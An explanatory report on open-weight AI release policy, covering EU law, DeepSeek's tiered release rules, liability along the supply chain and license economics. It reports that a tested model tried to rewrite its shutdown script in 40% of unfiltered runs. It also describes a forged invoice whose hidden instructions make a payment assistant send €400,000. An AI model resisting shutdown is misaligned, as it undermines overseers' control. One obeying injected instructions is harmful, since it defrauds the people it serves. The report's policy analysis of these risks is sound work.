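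The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The amendment appears to leave the exemption and its upper limit in place. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes numerous targeted changes that leave the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach intact. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, although providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

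A separate exemption covers complete AI systems, not the models inside them. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, which marks up the proposed amendment, excludes open source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other rules, such as the list of banned practices. A product builder therefore cannot avoid the rules for a high-risk product by publishing it as open source.

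The exemption gives developers of mid-sized models a modest incentive to avoid restrictive license terms, but it gives developers of leading models no reason to prefer one license over another.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which further duties apply. Testers choose an area of harm, such as attacks on computer networks, and give the model tasks that a real attacker would face. They then compare the results with the threshold, which is set in advance. This measures the danger much more directly than counting the operations used to train the model.

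OpenAI provided an early example for open weights in 2025. When it planned gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, it committed to testing the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal procedure for assessing risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It delayed the release in July, citing safety, and published the weights in August. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggested that the commitment might set an important precedent. OpenAI had agreed to structured tests while it could still decide not to publish the weights. But the tests were voluntary, OpenAI had written the framework itself, and nobody outside the company supervised the process.

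Other cases from that year show how much depended on the developer. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The two companies thus treated models of similar general ability in opposite ways, although Özcan and colleagues concede that such benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. Meta had a safety framework but published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against it.

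DeepSeek drew similar criticism over a later model, V3.2. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, argues that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that DeepSeek had no excuse for skipping safety tests because some future model will be that capable. It gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people discovered after its release could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn from its official source, but copies still circulate.

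A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks an ability, or only because the testers did not find the right way to bring it out. Attackers can spend months on a problem that testers worked on for a week, and they can connect the model to tools that did not exist at the time of the tests. Tests of a published model must also account for recipients' ability to remove its safeguards.

Even agreeing on what to measure can be hard. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organization RAND. The National Academies mainly studied specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, while RAND studied general language models. Both found that the systems of the time still required considerable expertise from the user, but RAND considered the problem much more urgent. A developer who set a threshold for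 biology from only one report could overlook the kind of model covered in the other. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and test methods with specialists in each field. Any law that makes testing mandatory will need similar thresholds and methods.

### Risk compared with existing models

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the additional harm attackers could expect to cause after the release, beyond what they could already cause with existing models, search engines and other tools. A developer that finds almost no additional risk has a good argument for publishing, because withholding the model would deprive hospitals, researchers and small companies of its benefits while barely hindering criminals, who can download something just as good.

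The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the existing level of danger is acceptable. If a published model is already too dangerous, a second model of equal ability adds little danger, so comparing the two would not show that either is too dangerous. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly urges the United States to consider what Chinese models can do, not only how far they trail American ones. CNAS is concerned with strategic competition, but the point applies to a release from any country.

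The choice of comparison also affects the answer. Comparing a published model with closed ones is fair only if the developer accounts for the closed providers' filters and monitoring, which the published model lacks. Otherwise, the developer could wrongly conclude that people can already get the same help elsewhere.

If competitors will publish an equally capable model in a few months, holding one back cannot prevent the eventual danger, but it can give defenders those months to fix weak systems. Comparing a model with what is available on the day of release does not account for the benefit of that delay.

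### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published its policy as a twelve-page summary on December 3, 2026. It still intends to release open weights, but it no longer assumes that every model qualifies. Approval to offer a model through its website or API does not cover publishing the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the two decisions as separate, each with its own assessment.

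The company assesses each model in four areas:

- Cyberattacks.
- Chemical and biological risks, including help with designing weapons.
- Harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale.
- Loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction, or people being unable to correct it or shut it down.

In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It then assigns one of three tiers.

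| Tier | The model's level in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyze the distance from a red line, reduce the risks, consider a staged release and obtain approval from the ethics committee |
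| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Do not publish unless the analysis confirms a documented margin of safety below the red line, and the committee approves |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. DeepSeek refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its categories of red lines.

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area rather than by an overall ranking, as TechNode explains in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model with average scores in mathematics and writing might be the best in the world at finding flaws in software, and an overall average would hide that.

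The tests examine what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the example of deception, where DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. That distinction is less reassuring for open weights than for a hosted service, because later training can change a model's inclinations while leaving its abilities intact.

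Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without the filters that protect its own service, since those filters stay on its servers. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and the results appeared in November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have understated the rate for people running their own copy by more than a factor of three.

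The test still measures the model as DeepSeek trained it. To test the worst case, the testers would also need to train a version to be harmful and test that.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the company's options, which include pausing, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability. Removing the ability could preserve most of the model's value, but only if a little more training does not restore the ability. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" something are promising but at an early stage, according to Özcan and colleagues.

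An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that release them. But the committee is internal and includes people whose work depends on releasing products. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

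Outsiders will be able to check some of the results. DeepSeek plans to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each release. The card will confirm the assessment, name the risk areas covered, summarize the results and give reasons for the decision. DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin at L3. Some secrecy is defensible because detailed results could help attackers, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the models for which evidence is most important.

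### A baseline that moves

DeepSeek's comparison with other models limits how much danger each release can add without further scrutiny, but not how much successive releases can add in total. Suppose experts could score a model's danger in one area and set the red line at 100, and the strongest open model scores 80. If developers take turns publishing models that are each 5% more dangerous than the last, the scores rise to 84, 88, 93, 97 and 102, and the fifth release crosses the red line.

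The red line is meant to prevent this, because it does not move when a competitor publishes a model. If the fifth model were DeepSeek's, it would be in L2 or L3, and the company would have to compare it with the red line. But if a rival published the model that scores 102, a DeepSeek model that scores 101 would be weaker than the strongest open model. It would then be in L1, which requires no red-line analysis.

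Other parts of the policy might still stop such a release. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, 程 (2026) reports that DeepSeek must estimate a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The company can also refuse any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the tiers would treat the model as routine, so the least careful developer would have loosened the rules for the others.

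This result is defensible if the two models differ only in score, because withholding the one at 101 protects hardly anyone once the one at 102 is public. But if the weaker model is much smaller, it may run on a single graphics processor instead of a rack of servers, so far more people can use it. Such a model can add a good deal of risk without being the strongest at anything, and a comparison of ability alone would place it in L1.

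A model's tier also falls over time, even if the model itself does not change. A model that matches the best closed systems today is in L3. It drops to L2 as those systems improve, and to L1 once someone publishes a stronger model. The lower tier may be justified if defenders have used the time to prepare, but the tiers do not depend on whether they have.

L2, the tier with the most detailed conditions, covers the gap between the best open and the best closed models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Mozilla's 2026 estimate is about four months. As the gap narrows, a model that outperforms the best open one is more likely to go straight into L3, where the decision depends on the red line.

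Much therefore depends on how DeepSeek draws that line. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits. Numerical limits would be easier to check but could give a false sense of precision, given the weaknesses of the tests. 程 identifies measuring the safety margin as one of the main unsolved problems for both DeepSeek and the whole industry. Outsiders can currently repeat the comparison with rival models, which limits each step, but they cannot verify the analysis that is supposed to limit the total.

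### Levels of access for riskier models

DeepSeek mainly decides between publishing the weights and withholding them, although it may stage a release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes more choices. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, or offer a sandbox, an isolated environment where people can experiment with the model without receiving the weights. If none of these is safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

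Approved access already exists for sensitive medical data. Özcan and colleagues point to UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information on volunteers, and to dbGaP, a similar American database. Researchers apply for access and, if accepted, must meet security standards that guard against leaks and misuse. The comparison is useful, but a leak of model weights would be worse in one respect. It would give everyone the ability that the approval process was meant to confine, whereas a leak of patient records harms the people in them. The more researchers a developer approves, the closer it comes to that outcome. A sandbox reduces the danger but rules out some research that requires the weights themselves.

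The proposal sets no numerical thresholds. It leaves these to safety institutes and specialists, and suggests that developers present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, for specific claims about a model's safety. Developers therefore bear the burden of proof at every level, whereas under DeepSeek's policy they have little to prove as long as a stronger open model exists.

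The intermediate levels of access also cost money, since someone has to check applicants, run the sandbox and watch for misuse. Özcan and colleagues expect developers who value openness to pay for this. They acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of access, leaving most of the world without them. They accept this, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on the limits.

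### Duties for the people who receive a model

All of these schemes bind the developer, but few impose obligations on recipients. In the hypothetical hospital network case, the developer might have placed its general-purpose model in L1 for cyberattacks. The modifier then trained it for security work, which could have raised it to L2. DeepSeek's tiers would not apply to the new version, because the policy governs only DeepSeek's own releases. The EU would treat the modifier as a provider only if the further training used more than a third of the original compute, and most modifiers use far less.

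DeepSeek lists license and acceptable use terms among its safeguards for open weights, and 程 reports that these terms cover the harms in all four areas. But DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT license, so a separate use policy might not bind anyone, as with Alibaba's Qwen models. The security standards for approved researchers in *Beyond the Binary* are the clearest duty on recipients in any of these schemes, but they apply only to models the public cannot download.

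There is a good case for going further, because a developer's tests describe the model only as it was on the day of release. When further training weakens safeguards by accident, standard tests often fail to detect the change, according to research that Özcan and colleagues cite. The modifier knows that the model has changed and what the new training was for. A host knows who its customers are. Duties could follow that knowledge and increase with the risk, for example as follows:

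| Risk in a given area | Duties of the developer | Duties of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No greater than that of existing open models, and well below the red line | Document the model and publish test results | Keep the notices |
| Greater than that of existing open models, but below the red line | Test without filters and after further training; release in stages; warn recipients of known dangers | Modifiers repeat the tests in any risk area their training affects, and disclose the results; hosts keep safeguards in place and report serious incidents |
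| Near or above the red line | Keep the weights from the public; offer a sandbox or approved access only if it is safe | Approved users protect the weights, do not pass them on and report any leak |

To fall in the first row, a model would need to be both no worse than what is available and acceptable in itself. Requiring both conditions avoids the gap in DeepSeek's L1. A modifier whose training moved a model from the first row to the second would take on the second row's duties.

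A duty to test every model after further training would be a burden. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, many made by hobbyists who could not test for biological risks and have no reason to. The duty should therefore depend on the purpose of the training. Someone who teaches a model to write like Jane Austen could rely on the developer's tests, but a company that trains it to break into networks would have to test it again. The developer could make this easier by sharing its tests, except any that would help an attacker. A rule based on purpose would still miss changes that training causes by accident, so hosts with many customers might have to run a basic check on every modified model they offer.

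A developer could write these duties into a release license, but could then no longer call the model open source. In the EU, a smaller model might also lose its open source exemption. Models that pose systemic risk do not get this exemption, so EU law does not discourage such a license for the models that need it most.

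## Who answers for harm along the chain

Duties to test, warn and report prevent some accidents. When an accident still happens, a release license can partly determine who bears the loss among the people who accept it, and the general law determines the rest. In Europe, that law will change on December 9, 2026, when new product liability rules begin to apply to software.

### Three meanings of responsibility

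A person can be responsible for something in three ways. They may have a task, such as testing a model before release. They may be to blame, because they did wrong or neglected a task. Or they may owe compensation, which is the legal meaning of liability. Often all three fall on one person, but the law can separate them. If an employee crashes the employer's van through careless driving, the employer normally pays for the damage, although the driver is to blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every precaution.

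In the hospital network case, the user is to blame for scanning a network without permission. The product builder was arguably responsible for limiting the scanner to networks whose owners had consented. The hospital will mainly want to know which of the five parties can pay.

A release license can assign tasks, as Ai2 did when it required a report on each altered version, and it can decide which party to the license bears a loss. It has less influence on blame, although a modifier who accepted a duty to test and ignored it is easier to blame than one who never had the duty. The license cannot take away the hospital's right to sue, because the hospital never agreed to it. If it could, two companies could agree that neither owes anything to the people they injure. BigScience's clause making users accountable for a model's output may therefore protect BigScience against those users, but not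 against someone who never accepted the license.

### Warranties, disclaimers and indemnities

A warranty is a promise about the thing supplied, for example that a model refuses certain requests. If the promise is false, the recipient can claim for the resulting loss. With a disclaimer, the supplier promises nothing and often excludes claims, as in the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually because a third party has sued them.

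Suppose a patient suffers an injury because the hospital's appointment system is down, and wins €100,000 from the product builder. The host had switched its filters off, and its contract with the builder contains an indemnity for harm that results from missing filters, so the host has to reimburse the builder. The patient can collect from the builder whether or not the host pays, and if the host has gone bankrupt, the builder bears the whole loss. If the host took the model under the MIT license, it has no contractual way to pass the loss up to the modifier or the developer.

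Indemnities can also protect the original contributors. Apache 2.0 lets a company that passes on the work sell its customers a warranty or an indemnity, provided that it protects those contributors against any resulting claims. This makes sense when the contributors earn nothing from the deal. Dietrich, Stihler and Daun report in *Open-Source and open access licensing* that panelists at a 2024 workshop on AI licenses described the ability to exclude liability as historically a key reason why people share open source software. Some panelists wanted a safe harbor for at least some contributors to open models. The panel also recognized that AI models can do more harm than ordinary software, so the practice of excluding liability may not carry over unchanged.

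Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. One that has compensated the victim can seek repayment from the others that were liable, and a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek it from a small software supplier.

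### The argument that responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) proposes a principle for dividing responsibility along the chain. Buytaert founded Drupal, open source software for building websites, and firmly supports open weights.

People largely decide what an AI system may do by choosing the data it can read, the tools it has and the actions that need someone's approval. For example, a model that can only draft a payment cannot send one. But developers also shape what a model does with its permissions, and a capable model may find a way around them, leaving the product builder with less control than they think.

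Buytaert then argues that these choices determine whether harm is possible, so responsibility should fall on whoever made them. A coding agent may generate a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the agent's permissions, the computer and the database allow it. Several people may share responsibility for one accident because each missed a different chance to prevent it. The argument relies on the common view that people should not answer for what they could not affect. It is more convincing about blame than about compensation, which the law often requires from people who did nothing wrong.

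With open weights, the separate parties described earlier make these choices. To these parties Buytaert adds repositories such as Hugging Face, which control their own security checks and what they display about a model's origin.

The Drupal project does not answer for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its code, but it controls how it handles security flaws. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. The developer of an open model could follow this precedent when announcing a newly discovered weakness, though it might have no fix to offer.

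Buytaert concludes that the law should place duties at each point of control, as it does with cars and alcohol. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. Bars need a license, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

Buytaert would allow a release to be blocked only as a last resort. There would have to be clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary product failures. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, but thought one eventually would.

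### Control that ends with publication

Buytaert accepts that the strongest argument for restricting a release is that nobody can undo it. This is a problem for the principle that responsibility follows control, which seems to let a developer escape responsibility for later harm by giving up control of the model. But the developer must remain responsible, because only the developer can decide to publish the model, and that decision may be the last chance anyone has to keep it from a criminal.

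The principle works better if responsibility depends on what each party controlled and could foresee when it made its own decision. Car makers lose control of every car they sell, but they still answer for brakes that were faulty when the car left the factory. Similarly, a developer would answer for skipping tests or leaving a known danger out of its documentation, but not for a change that nobody could have predicted.

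Removing safeguards takes so little training that it is easy to predict others will do it. A developer that relies on safeguards to justify a release should therefore take responsibility for how easily others can remove them. Buytaert already counts the release decision among the developer's responsibilities, so the principle still holds despite the objection. But it gives the developer more responsibility than the comparison with Drupal suggests.

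### Control without money

The party with the most control may be unable to pay. Imagine a hobbyist with €10,000 in savings, whose retrained model has a 5% chance of causing a loss of €400,000. The expected loss is €20,000, but the hobbyist can lose no more than €10,000, so their own expected loss is only €500. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives them a reason to spend up to €500 on prevention, when spending thousands might be worthwhile. If the loss occurs, the victim recovers a fortieth of it.

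The law has several ways to close this gap, and each makes someone pay for more than they controlled. Courts can let the victim collect everything from any one of the liable parties, which must then recover what it can from the others. Legislators can hold a company closer to the victim liable in place of one that is absent or bankrupt, or they can require insurance. The European Union's directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where no liable company can pay.

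Buytaert's own example of the bar suggests that such rules can be fair. The drunk driver has far more control over the car, but the bar profited from the drinks, could have refused to serve them and is more likely to have insurance. A host that sells access to a hobbyist's model is in a similar position. If the host has to pay for the model's failures, it will check models before offering them, and it may stop offering hobbyists' models. That would hurt small developers, and legislators would have to weigh that harm against the benefit to victims.

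### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

Economists who study law begin with costs instead of control. In their view, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider" in the terms of the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of the loss × size of the loss

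Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI assistant to pay its invoices. A criminal sends a forged invoice with hidden instructions to pay into a new account, and the assistant transfers €400,000. If the chance of this is 5% a year, the expected loss is €20,000. The product builder could require a person to approve every payment to a new account, which might prevent 90% of such losses. The developer could train the model more thoroughly to ignore instructions inside documents, which might prevent 40%. With invented costs, the comparison looks like this:

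| Precaution | Yearly cost, one product | Loss prevented, one product | Yearly cost, 1,000 products | Loss prevented, 1,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of payments to new accounts | €3,000 | €18,000 | €3 million | €18 million |
| Better training of the model | €500,000 | €8,000 | €500,000 | €8 million |

For a single product, human approval is the better choice, and improving the model's training would waste money. If a thousand products use the model, better training prevents €16 of losses for every euro spent, while human approval prevents only €6. Better training would be worthwhile even if every product builder had already introduced approval, because it would prevent 40% of the remaining €2 million in annual losses, saving €800,000 at a cost of €500,000. A rule that placed all liability on product builders would give the developer no reason to improve the training.

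The economic rule usually points to someone with control, since nobody else can prevent the harm. It is most useful when several parties have control, because it gives a reason to choose among them. But courts rarely know what each party's precautions would cost, and the party with the cheapest precaution may not know of the danger. A developer that has discovered a weakness can easily warn others, so there is a good case for making it liable if it stays silent, even where a product builder is better placed to act on the warning.

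### One loss, different facts

The furniture maker's loss could also involve every party in the chain. Suppose the developer trained its model to ignore instructions inside documents, a modifier retrained it on bookkeeping records, and a host sold access to the new version, which the product builder then connected to its customers' bank accounts. Who should bear the €400,000 loss would depend on who removed the safeguard, who granted access to the money and who knew of the weakness.

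If the modifier removed the safeguard deliberately and told nobody, the modifier bears most of the blame. If the modifier disclosed the removal, blame shifts toward the product builder, which connected a model with a known weakness to a bank account. If retraining destroyed the safeguard by accident, a company that sells bookkeeping models should have tested for that. A hobbyist who published the model as an experiment has a better excuse, and a product builder who used it to handle payments took the risk. If the safeguard never worked, the modifier bears little blame.

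Access to the money matters just as much. A product builder that let the assistant pay any amount to any account by default failed to take the simplest precaution. If the builder required approval for payments above €5,000 and the furniture maker's finance manager switched the requirement off, much of the loss should stay with the furniture maker, unless the builder had made approval so cumbersome that most customers did the same and the builder knew it. If an employee connected the assistant to the bank against the builder's instructions, nobody further up the chain granted the access.

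Knowledge can outweigh both. If the developer's own tests showed that slight retraining destroyed the safeguard, it should have warned modifiers of this specifically, because a general caution would not be enough. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often contain only broad disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures observed. Developers also rarely disclose in a standard form which other models shaped a model's safety behavior, so a product builder cannot tell where that behavior came from. A host that had received complaints about the same fraud from other customers could have suspended the model, and it becomes more responsible the longer it waits. If nobody knew or could have known of the weakness, nobody is to blame, and the law must either leave the loss with the furniture maker or move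 it to a company that profited from the model.

A release license could require modifiers to disclose any safeguard they remove and require everyone in the chain to pass on warnings. This would prevent some losses and leave a record of who knew what. The license could also require a modifier who concealed the removal to indemnify the companies further down the chain, although they could recover only as much as the modifier is able to pay.

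### Modifiers under the EU's AI Act

Under the guideline on modifiers, someone who retrains a model becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the original compute. If the developer used 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 10^24 to become its provider. Retraining the whole model on 100 million tokens of bookkeeping records takes 3 × 10^19 operations, about 33,000 times less than that threshold, but could still destroy a safeguard.

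The European Commission chose a high threshold so that most people who build on existing models would avoid the burden. A modifier who crosses it normally has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, a third of the relevant legal threshold applies instead. That legal threshold is 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk.

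A developer's license terms can also shift the role of provider to another company. If the developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, that company becomes the provider. This is an unusual case of a private license changing what a public authority can demand, and from whom.

These rules assign tasks but do not give the furniture maker a right to compensation. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and they interpret only the AI Act. A modifier far below the compute threshold can still be liable as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

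### The European Product Liability Directive

The furniture maker could not claim under the European Union's directive, because only natural persons can. A private customer who lost €4,000 to the same fraud would also have difficulty. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Both victims would have to rely on contract law or national rules about negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

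The patient injured after the hospital's system failed has a better claim. The product builder is the manufacturer of the network assistant and is also liable for defective components it built in. The host may count as the maker of a component too, because the definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

Someone who substantially modifies a model can become a manufacturer, regardless of how much compute the modification uses. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Removing a model's refusals could easily count as substantial.

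The patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The user's misconduct does not reduce the companies' liability, and each liable company can owe the full amount. Courts can order the companies to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if a company refuses, or if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules matter in a long chain because the patient cannot know which company's training had which effect.

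A developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, and a modifier can do so by showing that the defect had nothing to do with its changes. The maker of a component can attribute the defect to the design of the finished product. A company can also avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defense.

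It is less certain that the directive covers the developer of an open-weight model. Under its preamble, software is a product even when people use it through the cloud, but mere information, such as e-books and source code, is not. A file of weights by itself could count as either. The directive also applies only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. An assistant launched in 2027 will be covered even if the model inside dates from 2025, so the product builder may have to answer for a component whose developer is outside the new rules.

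Free and open source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The exemption is meant to protect innovation and research, according to the preamble, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces. A research institute could probably rely on it. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might not, since even free supply can be commercial. A use restriction might also disqualify a model, because the preamble describes open source software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

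The license could also affect who is liable for a modified model. Someone who modifies a model becomes a manufacturer only if the change is outside the original manufacturer's control, and a change is within that control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. The MIT license authorizes every change, so on a literal reading, a developer that publishes commercially under MIT could remain liable for the effects of someone else removing a safeguard. A court might well find that a general permission to everyone is not consent to a particular change. But the risk gives commercial developers a reason to forbid the removal of safeguards, even if they expect some people to do it anyway.

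### Light duties for open source stewards

Some organizations support open source projects without selling the software. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, calls such an organization a steward if its support is sustained, the software is intended for commercial use, and the organization plays a main role in keeping the project viable. Support can mean hosting the code or steering its development. Hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially.

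Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, stewards of open-source software have much lighter duties than manufacturers. *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires them to document a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by developers. Some of the act's provisions apply from September 2026 and the whole act from December 2027, according to the law firm BCLP's guide *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

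If a nonprofit foundation maintained the bookkeeping model, it might be a steward, and its policy should then address vulnerabilities like the model's susceptibility to hidden instructions. However, the act defines software as computer code, so it may not cover weights. The steward rules also give the furniture maker no claim for its €400,000. They are still a useful template for a release license, because they require only things that an organization without sales revenue can afford, such as a policy and a way to report flaws.

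### Liability bills in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to hold AI companies liable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking to face civil and criminal liability (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Their bill seems to fit the hospital case better than the forged invoice. Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). By contrast, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from some claims if they publish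 a model card and key design details, according to PYMNTS.

The politics of AI liability are unsettled. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his own Republican Party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and are preparing bills on liability and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

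The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, shows in detail how such a law might assign liability along the chain. Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office. The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would apply a similar rule to deployers.

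The federal bill differs from the European directive on several points:

| | Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Natural persons | Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general; unclear for companies |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Covered |
| Several liable parties | Each can owe the full amount | Each owes the part that its conduct caused |
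| Developer out of reach | An importer or representative answers, or in some cases a distributor | The deployer answers in the developer's place |
| Disclaimers | No effect on the injured person | Unenforceable, even against a deployer, if they unreasonably limit liability |
| Time limit | Three years from discovery, and normally ten years from release | Four years from discovery |

The furniture maker's loss would count as harm under the bill, but it is unclear whether the company could sue. The definition of a claimant includes corporations, while the section on lawsuits mentions only individuals and attorneys general.

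The bill raises the same problem with permissive licenses as the European directive. The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change would count as substantial only if the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that used the MIT license would have authorized every change. Forbidding the removal of safeguards might not protect the developer much either, since any competent developer can anticipate that someone will remove them.

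The bill's rule on absent developers could affect open-weight models even more. If an American product builder used a Chinese model whose developer was beyond the reach of American courts, the builder could be liable as if it had developed the model itself. It could seek reimbursement from the developer but probably wouldn't get it. Product builders would therefore have reason to prefer models from developers that can pay, and to ask for an indemnity before building on anyone else's.

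## Licenses that charge large commercial users

An indemnity is only useful if the developer has the money to pay it. A developer that publishes its weights may earn little from hosts, the companies that sell access to the model, because a permissive license doesn't require them to contribute to the cost of training. Since 2023, several developers have kept their weights free for most people but required some large companies to ask for permission first. One developer is now trying to use that requirement to get a share of hosts' revenue.

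### Who earns from a published model

Suppose generating a million tokens with a model costs $6, whoever runs it, and the developer needs another $3 to recover the cost of training. The developer loses money at any price below $9, but a host that downloaded the weights can charge $7 and make a profit.

American cloud companies have sold access to Chinese models for some time. Amazon was offering DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and the licenses of such models generally did not require hosts to share revenue, according to China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026). In April 2026 Microsoft priced Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. More money is now at stake because coding tools and AI agents use far more tokens per task, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.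 Cloud companies had earlier hosted open source products from MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp without paying for them, so all three software companies changed their licenses in a wave that began in 2018.

Hosts also help a developer by adding computing capacity. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and demand for it strained the company's own capacity, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Hosts that buy their own processors serve customers whom Moonshot could not. Few customers can afford to run a model of that size themselves, so most of the money that others make by selling access to K3 passes through a host. A license that charges only hosts can therefore collect a share of most of that money.

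### From user counts to revenue tests

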